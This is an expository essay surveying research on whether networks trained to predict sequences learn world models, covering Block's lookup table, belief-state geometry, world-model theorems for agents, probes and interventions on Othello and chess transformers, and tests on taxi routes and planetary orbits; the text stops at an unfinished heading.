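The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary table of this kind in 1981 to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. The programmers of Block's machine have written down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. After each message from the other person, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It would pass any test of that length, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers who wrote the list had done all the thinking. Such a machine could not exist in our universe, but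 it only had to be logically possible for Block's argument to work.

A chess version of Block's machine would be a table that stores the right probabilities for the next move after every sequence of moves. It would have the lowest possible loss, so accurate prediction alone doesn't establish understanding. The argument that the best predictor must understand the game also assumes limited storage. In terms of minimum description length, the table would save bits on encoding the games, but the table itself would take vastly more bits to store.

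Even without the full table, a network could predict well by combining stored openings with thousands of local regularities that hold in most positions, and never learn a general procedure for finding legal moves. The claim about the shortest procedure is meant to rule this out, because the rules fit on a few pages while a collection of local regularities has to keep growing as the loss falls. This is plausible for the rules, but less clear for people's preferences among legal moves, which may have no short description.

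### What an ideal predictor has to track

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, describes exactly what an ideal predictor must remember. The predictor can treat two pasts alike if they give the same probabilities for the whole future, but must otherwise distinguish them. The groups of pasts it can treat alike are the smallest set of states that allows optimal prediction.

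Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. The predictor doesn't know where in the cycle it started:

- If it has seen 01, the next digit must be the random one, and a 0 must follow it.
- If it has seen 10, there are two equally likely explanations. The 0 may have been the random digit, in which case 0 and 1 follow. Or the 1 may have been the random digit, in which case 1 and another random digit follow.

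In both cases, the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that treated the two pasts alike would predict the next digit equally well, but would do worse on the one after it. So a system trained only to predict the next token may need to hold information about later tokens.

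The predictor's probabilities for the current place in the cycle are its belief state. After each digit, the ideal predictor updates them by Bayes' rule:

new belief in place j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in place i) × P(this digit, then place j | place i)

In chess, if White advances two pawns one after the other, the order usually doesn't affect what can follow. Shai and colleagues argue that the belief states of a game like chess are the board states, provided each board state fixes the probabilities of all future moves. The board state here includes some facts that the positions of the pieces don't show, such as whether the king has moved and can no longer castle.

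Human players don't quite meet the condition. Monroe and colleagues found that their predictions improved substantially when they gave the network the last seven positions as well as the current one, but going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain. Earlier moves presumably carry information about a player's plans and weaknesses, so an ideal predictor of human moves would track the board and something about the two players.

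Shai and colleagues then looked for belief states in small transformers. They trained one on a source with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and for this source the ideal predictor's beliefs form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal numbers to the triangle, and it reproduced the fractal, including for inputs they had not used in the fitting. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and refitted the map, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

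Another transformer learned from a source that produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many belief states for this source give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95). They matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that didn't affect its next prediction.

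The theory doesn't strictly require this of a transformer. It applies to systems that carry only an internal state from one step to the next, whereas a transformer can access the whole input at each step. The result is therefore an empirical finding about what training produced, though on sources with at most five hidden states and three symbols. Shai and colleagues showed only that the beliefs are present and did not test whether the network uses them to update its predictions. A belief about chess positions would need a separate number for every possible position, so a network could hold it only in a heavily compressed form.

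### Agents that must contain a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents, which choose actions to reach goals. An agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

Their proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's attempts to grip a certain object succeed 70% of the time, and you want to find that number without seeing inside the robot. You give it a goal that requires pressing one of two buttons and then making 100 attempts. Pressing left achieves the goal if at most k attempts succeed, and pressing right achieves it if more than k do. A competent robot presses right when k is 20 and left when k is 95. It switches somewhere near 70, and the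 switching point gives you the probability. Doing the same for every action in every state recovers the whole world model.

If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. δ is its failure rate, meaning its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models.

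The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that its probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the state fully, and chooses without randomness. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices by such an agent can reveal nothing about the probabilities.

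Real agents may do well at most goals and fail completely at others, which violates the assumption about failure rates. Richens and colleagues trained agents like this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. Later work relaxes other assumptions:

- Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment.
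- Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average, and shows that agents in partly hidden environments need a memory that works like a belief state.
- *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that competence at a limited set of goals can guarantee an accurate model of particular transitions. An agent could therefore have a good model of some parts of its world and a poor one of others.

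None of these theorems proves the argument about chess, because a network that predicts moves isn't choosing actions to reach a goal. The theorems are more directly relevant to language models trained to carry out long tasks, although those models work in changing environments whose states nobody can fully list.

They also reveal little about how an agent works. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices, so it would apply equally to a gigantic table that listed the right action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, and that the agent may not use it for planning. Similarly, anyone could recover the rules of chess from a perfect predictor of moves by listing the moves to which it gives a probability of zero. The rules could also be recovered from Block's chess table, so showing that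 a system applies the rules requires looking inside it.

### Detective stories and prime numbers

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument for text in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). In his example, the detective on the last page of a mystery novel is about to name the culprit, and a system has to predict the next word. Sutskever says a system that predicts it well must have gone deep into the meaning of the novel. He adds that understanding is a nebulous concept, but anyone can measure how well a system predicts.

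In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever made the general claim more strongly, saying that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality" that produced it. To the objection that this is only statistics, he answered, "Like it is statistics but what is statistics?" He meant that a system can compress the statistics of what people write only by capturing what produces them, including people's thoughts and feelings. In a talk the same month, covered in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he described text as a projection of the world.

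The detective story argument has the same weak points as the chess argument. If there are eight equally likely suspects, the culprit's name has a surprisal of 3 bits. For a reader who has narrowed them down to two, it has a surprisal of 1 bit. Over a novel of 100,000 words, that 2-bit difference lowers the average loss by only 0.00002 bits a word, so training would only weakly favour this reasoning if it helped with nothing else. But working out who knew what, and who is lying, also helps to predict dialogue, court reports and arguments on the internet, so the reductions in loss add up over the training text.

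A model could also get part of the saving without following the clues. Mystery writers like to make the culprit someone the reader has met early and doesn't suspect, so a model could use that convention to guess better than chance. It could also have memorised the answer to a famous novel from reviews, so only a new novel makes a fair test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that predicting a writer can be harder than being one. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer of the line "8633, 89, 97" picked two primes and multiplied them. To predict the rest of the line after seeing 8633, a predictor has to find the factors, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large. The same is true of more ordinary text. A scientist reports the result of an experiment after seeing it, while the predictor has to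 give it a probability beforehand. A writer makes a spelling mistake without effort, but predicting it takes knowledge of the mistakes such writers make.

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* adds an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write down what happens to their patients, such as a bat farmer who arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. To predict the notes accurately, a system would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors lack. With thousands of similar cases, counting would be enough to link the cough to the fever, but a theory becomes useful when a patient has a combination of symptoms that no earlier patient had.

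These examples refute the idea that a system trained to predict human text can never know more than the people who wrote it, but they don't show how much any given model knows. One reply to Yudkowsky imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but strongly encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the code, which is harder than almost anything people have done. A player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the games, and you can't infer that player's skill from the difficulty of perfect play. Similarly, a language model that can't factor a product of two enormous primes can spread its probability over plausible digits and lower its average loss by predicting easier text better.

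## What has been found inside networks trained only on moves?

Researchers have looked for an internal representation of the board most closely in networks trained on Othello. Two players take turns on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the middle. On each turn, a player places a disc to trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player who can't do this passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

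The record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs. It leaves out which discs changed colour, and some change many times. Someone with only the record would have to replay the game to list the legal moves after 30 moves.

### A network that predicts legal moves

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) reported that transformers can learn to predict legal chess moves from game records, but left open how the networks represent the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied that question in *Emergent World Representations* using Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise.

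The network was a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Each token was one of the 60 squares where an Othello player can put a disc, and nothing in the input indicated which squares are neighbours. One copy of the network learned from 20 million games in which a computer had picked legal moves at random, and another from about 110,000 championship games. The best predictor of a random game spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves, so it only has to learn the rules, whereas a predictor of human chess also has to learn which moves players prefer.

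On new games, the move the network rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93.29% without training.

To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of Othello's four possible first moves and trained a new copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen. Different sequences can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may have come up in training, but the network's input never included a board.

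Checking only whether the most probable move is legal is a lenient test. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the network gave to all illegal moves. This total was low early in the game but rose to 7.1% by the 58th move.

### Reading the board with probes

After each layer, the network holds 512 numbers for every move in the record. Li and colleagues collected these numbers for many positions and trained a small classifier, called a probe, for each square. Each probe uses the numbers to classify its square as black, white or empty. They kept the network fixed while training the probes, then tested the probes on positions they had not been trained on.

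A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong on the trained network, only a little better than the 26.7% on an untrained network, whose activity still carries some trace of the moves. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained network but no lower than 25.4% on the untrained one.

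The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. The poor results on the untrained network count against this but don't rule it out, because training could have arranged the moves into a form that lets the probe complete the computation.

### Changing the board inside the network

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. Suppose some of the 512 numbers held an exact copy of the board, but no later step of the calculation used them. A probe could read the board without error, yet erasing the copy would not change the predicted moves. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

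Li and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose a square, for example one with a white disc.
2. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe reported a black disc on that square. The record of moves stayed the same.
3. They let the network continue its calculation and repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activity from earlier moves, which still reflects the original board.
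4. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

If the altered board had ten legal moves, for instance, the researchers took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Without the intervention, the network averaged 2.68 such errors because it was predicting moves for the original board. The intervention reduced the average to 0.12.

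The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, so no stored game could have supplied the right moves. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The probes were trained only on the contents of squares, not on moves. Changing the network's activity until a probe's output indicated a different disc also changed the predicted moves, as the rules require. This is hard to explain unless the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

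Li and colleagues also used interventions to find out which squares affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares whose discs made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if experts consider the whole position when choosing moves.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) shows why the linear probes had failed. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not as black or white.

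To get the colour from this, a probe has to combine whether the disc belongs to the player to move with whether that player is Black. The disc is black if both are true or both are false, and white if only one is true. No weighted sum can express this rule, but a non-linear probe can learn it. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", and these probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

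Part of the board is easy to infer from the moves without tracking which discs were flipped, so a probe's score should be compared with a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a baseline classifier that received only a summary of the moves, including whether a player had put a disc on the square, which player and how long ago. That summary describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

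| What reads the squares | Labels | Squares read correctly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, untrained network | Black, white, empty | 73.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear probe, trained network | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Baseline that ignores flips | Black, white, empty | 80% | Garg |
| Non-linear probe, trained network | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | Li and colleagues |
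| Baseline that ignores flips | Mine, yours, empty | 81% | Garg |
| Linear probe, trained network | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | Nanda and colleagues |

The original linear probes did no better than the baseline, so they gave no evidence that the network had computed which discs had been flipped. The probes for "mine" and "yours" did far better. Their success also largely rules out the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board, because a weighted sum is too simple to replay a game of Othello.

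The linear representation makes interventions simpler too. Each label for each square corresponds to a direction, a list of 512 numbers that can be added to the network's activity:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction for "mine" turned an opponent's disc into one's own and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the original method did. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

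The network also seems to have a way to find legal moves without using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the 30th move on, the network increasingly arrived at the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. They suggest that simpler cues can be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Interventions on the board still worked at that stage, so the network seems to use both methods.

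### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello records, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With more than 20 million random games, all of them chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With 2 million games, the rate was roughly 8% to 17%, so learning the rules took a lot of data. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, even the best-trained ones made errors in about 3% to 6% of cases.

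Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different models represent games in similar ways. They looked for a linear map that would turn one model's internal activity into another's, and after this alignment the similarity was mostly between 75% and 95%. But the models they compared had been trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on random games, so what they shared can't have been an accurate grasp of the rules.

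The paper presents its results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument that a learner can't get meaning from form alone. The results do show that a network can recover something absent from its data. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a game's moves completely determine the board, whereas a text leaves out most of the situation it describes.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides a better test of what networks share by training single networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Directions found with probes for ordinary Othello could change the network's representation of the board in this variant nearly as well as directions found for the variant itself. In another experiment, both games had the same rules, but one used scrambled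 names for the squares. The network represented the two boards in the same way except for a rotation. After correcting for the rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way, so the representation doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

### How the network works out the board

None of these experiments shows how the network computes the board position from the moves. A person would replay the game one move at a time, but a game can have 60 moves, and a transformer with eight layers has only eight steps, each building on the last.

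Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found that OthelloGPT relies on many local rules (*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, 2024). For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's representation of the board towards B4, C4 and D4 belonging to that player. This is only a heuristic, because the disc on A4 may have trapped discs along a different line. Later layers correct the neuron's mistakes. The rule applies only to these squares, so the same pattern one row down needs another neuron.

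Other neurons detect the lines of discs that make a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such lines on the board, and found that neurons in just three of the layers detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because edges and corners are rarely available early. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure, but their best guess was that it has only a collection of heuristics.

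In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree for each neuron. The tree uses the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move to predict how strongly the neuron responds. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in response for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

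They also switched off the neurons for one line that makes a move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move lost at least 99% of its probability in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different line made it legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But the move usually kept more than 1% of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't reduce to rules of this kind.

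### Do local rules make a world model?

The answer depends partly on the definition. Chawla and colleagues count any internal representation from which the state of the game can be reconstructed, and the Othello network clearly has one. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) also requires the internal state to change in approximately the same way as the real game state. The network meets this condition too, since its internal board is almost always right after each move, but it works out the board using many special-case rules.

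This is evidence against the premise that training finds something close to the shortest procedure. A short program can apply the rules of Othello without error, while the network has 25 million parameters and still makes mistakes. Garg found that the network's top-ranked move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall, but in only 98.67% of positions just after a player had passed. The record doesn't mark passes, so a predictor has to infer them from the board.

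The short program is the wrong comparison in one respect, however, because it updates the board after every move and the network has too few layers to do that. One reply to Lin and colleagues' post suggests that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best method available to this kind of network. Finzi and colleagues similarly concluded from experiments with cellular automata that a predictor with little time to compute may need a longer description than the rule that produced the data.

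The word "heuristic" also fits some of the local rules better than others. The rule about A4 is a guess that is often right. But the 1,036 lines are exactly the cases that the rule for legal moves covers on an 8 × 8 board, so a network that detected all of them would apply that rule without error. The lines don't cover a 10 × 10 board, but neither do the training data.

The local rules also contribute to a common representation. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced the separate directions for each square with one set of vectors for squares, another for their contents, and a rule for combining them. This read the board with 99% accuracy, and interventions based on it worked almost perfectly. The saving in dimensions was modest, since the 64 squares still took 52. The stronger evidence for a common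 representation is that the vectors for the squares formed a surface that showed the board's rows and columns, although training never indicated which squares are neighbours.

The network seems to have a model of the board and to use it. What it has learned of the rules is something between a general procedure and a lookup table. It works on boards that never occur in any game, but it consists of many separate pieces, some only approximately right.

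### Chess games between people

Random games have little in common with anything people write. The Othello network trained on championship games gave weaker results, and even non-linear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of its squares. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had been trained on too few games. He trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many. Both processed the game records one character at a time.

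The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. All of the 100 games that Karvonen checked had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating stored games. Linear probes classified each square into one of 13 categories (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either color). They were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

For the intervention, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and removed it from the internal board. Without the intervention, only about 41% of the network's next moves were legal on the board without that piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. The intervention raised this to 92%, but it also made the positions of other pieces less distinct. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports chess tests that suggest only a weak causal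 link between the board that probes read and the predicted moves.

An ideal predictor of human moves would also track something about the players, so Karvonen trained probes to tell whether a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time for the larger network, compared with 69.3% for an untrained one.

He then averaged the network's activity over games between strong players, did the same for weak players, and used the difference as a "skill" direction. Subtracting it cut the larger network's score against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score only slightly, to 72.3%.

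The effect was much greater in games that began with 20 random moves. The network scored 16.7% in these games, and 43.2% with the skill direction added. Karvonen suggests that the random moves resembled the play of weak players, so the network predicted more weak moves. The skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network could play better than it did, but its training rewarded it for predicting the players' moves.

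### Chess learned from an engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a much stronger chess network. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, their program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the best predicted result, without tree search.

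The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Stockfish solved 99.8% when given a twentieth of a second for each legal move.

This experiment is evidence against the claim that a network can only look up stored answers. Most positions after the opening were new, so the network must have learned a general way to estimate the evaluations that Stockfish, a strong chess engine, computes by searching. The experiment is not evidence that predicting moves leads a network to discover the board, because the input described the position of every piece. The network also learned from Stockfish's evaluation of each move rather than from the moves people chose.

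Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that worked from the record of moves. It reached a rating of 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. This test is closer to the case in the argument, but they measured only how well the model played, not whether it represented the board.

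## When does accurate prediction come without the rules behind the data?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the chosen column is already full. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs, and a program gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. The program has no information about the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

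Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor that allows every legal move and no illegal one, in every position, has recovered the rules of the game. Their example shows that a predictor can come very close to this standard and still have recovered none of them. Coming that close without the rules is harder in Othello and chess, where most moves are illegal, but a network that nearly always predicts legal moves could still have large gaps in its model of the board.

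To find such gaps, Vafa and colleagues look more than one move ahead. Two positions differ if some series of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, even when the next move alone doesn't separate them. This gives two tests:

- If two histories lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- If two histories lead to different positions, the model should recognise continuations that are legal after only one of them.

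### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on driving directions. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and the compass directions to drive between them. One network learned from the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another learned from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the city.

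All three networks nearly always predicted a legal turn. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its activity 91% of the time. But it did badly on the new tests and on routes with detours, where the researchers replaced some of its turns with random legal ones.

| Trained on | Legal next turn | Score for same position | Score for different positions | Valid routes with 10% detours |
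|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The true map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Replacing 1% of the turns reduced the share of the first network's routes that were valid from 99% to 69%. A driver with a map would plan a new route after a detour, but this network was trained only on efficient journeys, and detours led to combinations of place and destination that such journeys never include.

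Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers took routes from the true map and added random errors at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the network's map. Despite this incoherent map, the network's routes were still valid 97% of the time when it faced detours on half of its turns.

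The two Othello networks of Li and colleagues differed in a similar way. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games did not group most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and it failed as soon as detours were introduced.

### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

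F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be, while Newton's also apply to falling apples and to rockets.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned about gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, made every bin a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it was.

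The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. The examples were sufficient, since a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well by looking up the two most similar examples.

In a larger test, the network learned to predict the strength of the force from about 9,000 solar systems. The researchers took five samples of its predictions and ran symbolic regression on each, which searches for a short formula that fits the numbers. It found a different formula each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search found Newton's law in all five samples of the lookup method's predictions.

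The result shows that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law or, apparently, any other simple law. It doesn't show that the network contains five laws of gravity, because a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and a search program returns some formula even when no short one fits.

The larger test also has a weakness. The force depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the strength of the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues tried to compensate by including two known values from each test system in the training data. They avoided the problem in the test on our own solar system by rescaling the forces within each orbit, and the network failed that test too.

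They also gave three leading language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet at 450 points and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the other force values, and most of their answers were poor. Newton's law appeared many times in the training data of all three, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. The test therefore measured whether a model recognises the law in unlabelled data, which is harder than applying it on request.

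### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might have learned Newtonian mechanics in a form that makes force hard to extract. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It uses only the network's behaviour when it learns something new, unlike the probes that read a board from a network's activity. A learner given few examples has to guess the outputs for other inputs, and its guesses reveal which inputs it treats as alike.

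1. The researchers make up a small data set in which the answer depends only on the true state. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this data set and record its answers for new inputs.
3. They repeat this with many other made-up data sets, each time starting from the original network.
4. They compare the answers for pairs of inputs. If the network extrapolates from the true state, two inputs in the same state should get matching answers from every copy, while inputs in different states should often get different ones.

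For the orbit network, they used 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Results were mixed in a much simpler world, where a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a row of up to five squares and can't leave the row. Every kind of network that Vafa and colleagues trained on records of these moves predicted a legal move 100% of the time. With five squares, a transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for treating histories that end on the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary from one token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Tracking the square requires only adding and subtracting 1, which suits a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at the whole record on every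 turn.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. The networks' top predictions were legal moves between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time, but the networks did worse on the inductive bias probe than they had with the row of squares.

The networks tended to confuse different Othello boards that had exactly the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. All five networks scored lower on boards with the same legal moves. In a related experiment, a network fine-tuned to write out the whole board often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

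If all legal moves are equally likely, this grouping keeps all the information needed to predict the next move. On the following turn, a transformer can recompute whatever it needs from the full record.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the networks had learned more about the board than which moves are legal. When fine-tuned to identify which colour has more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. The probe's scores for Othello also come from a narrow sample of 210 ten-move openings that all end in the same position. These scores support the claim that the networks favour legal moves over the full board when they learn from a few examples, but they don't show that the networks fail to represent the full board.

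### Ellipses first, then forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues' orbit network failed partly because of choices made before training. One choice was to divide positions into 7,000 bins and treat each bin as a token. Each bin was given a random embedding, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues searched the trained network's embeddings for a direction that matched the true coordinates, the best match had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map, though the network might have stored a better map in a non-linear form.

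In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the error in the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Fewer bins give a better map but coarser predictions.

Using the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need to learn a map, but when the network predicts a whole orbit step by step, each small error feeds into the next prediction, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted more accurately than the best token-based network at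 every size of data set they tried.

This network had learned Kepler's description. When Liu and colleagues gave it 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. When they gave it just two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws because, for small time steps,

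next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Two positions cover too little of the curve to fit an ellipse reliably, so a network given only two has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

Liu and colleagues showed that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent forces. But they limited its context to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they simplified the problem to a single planet with one time step. They read the forces from the network but did not change them to see whether the predictions changed. The network with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for the best long-range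 predictions would have favoured Kepler's ellipses, so they had to restrict the context to get a network that represented Newton's forces.

### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

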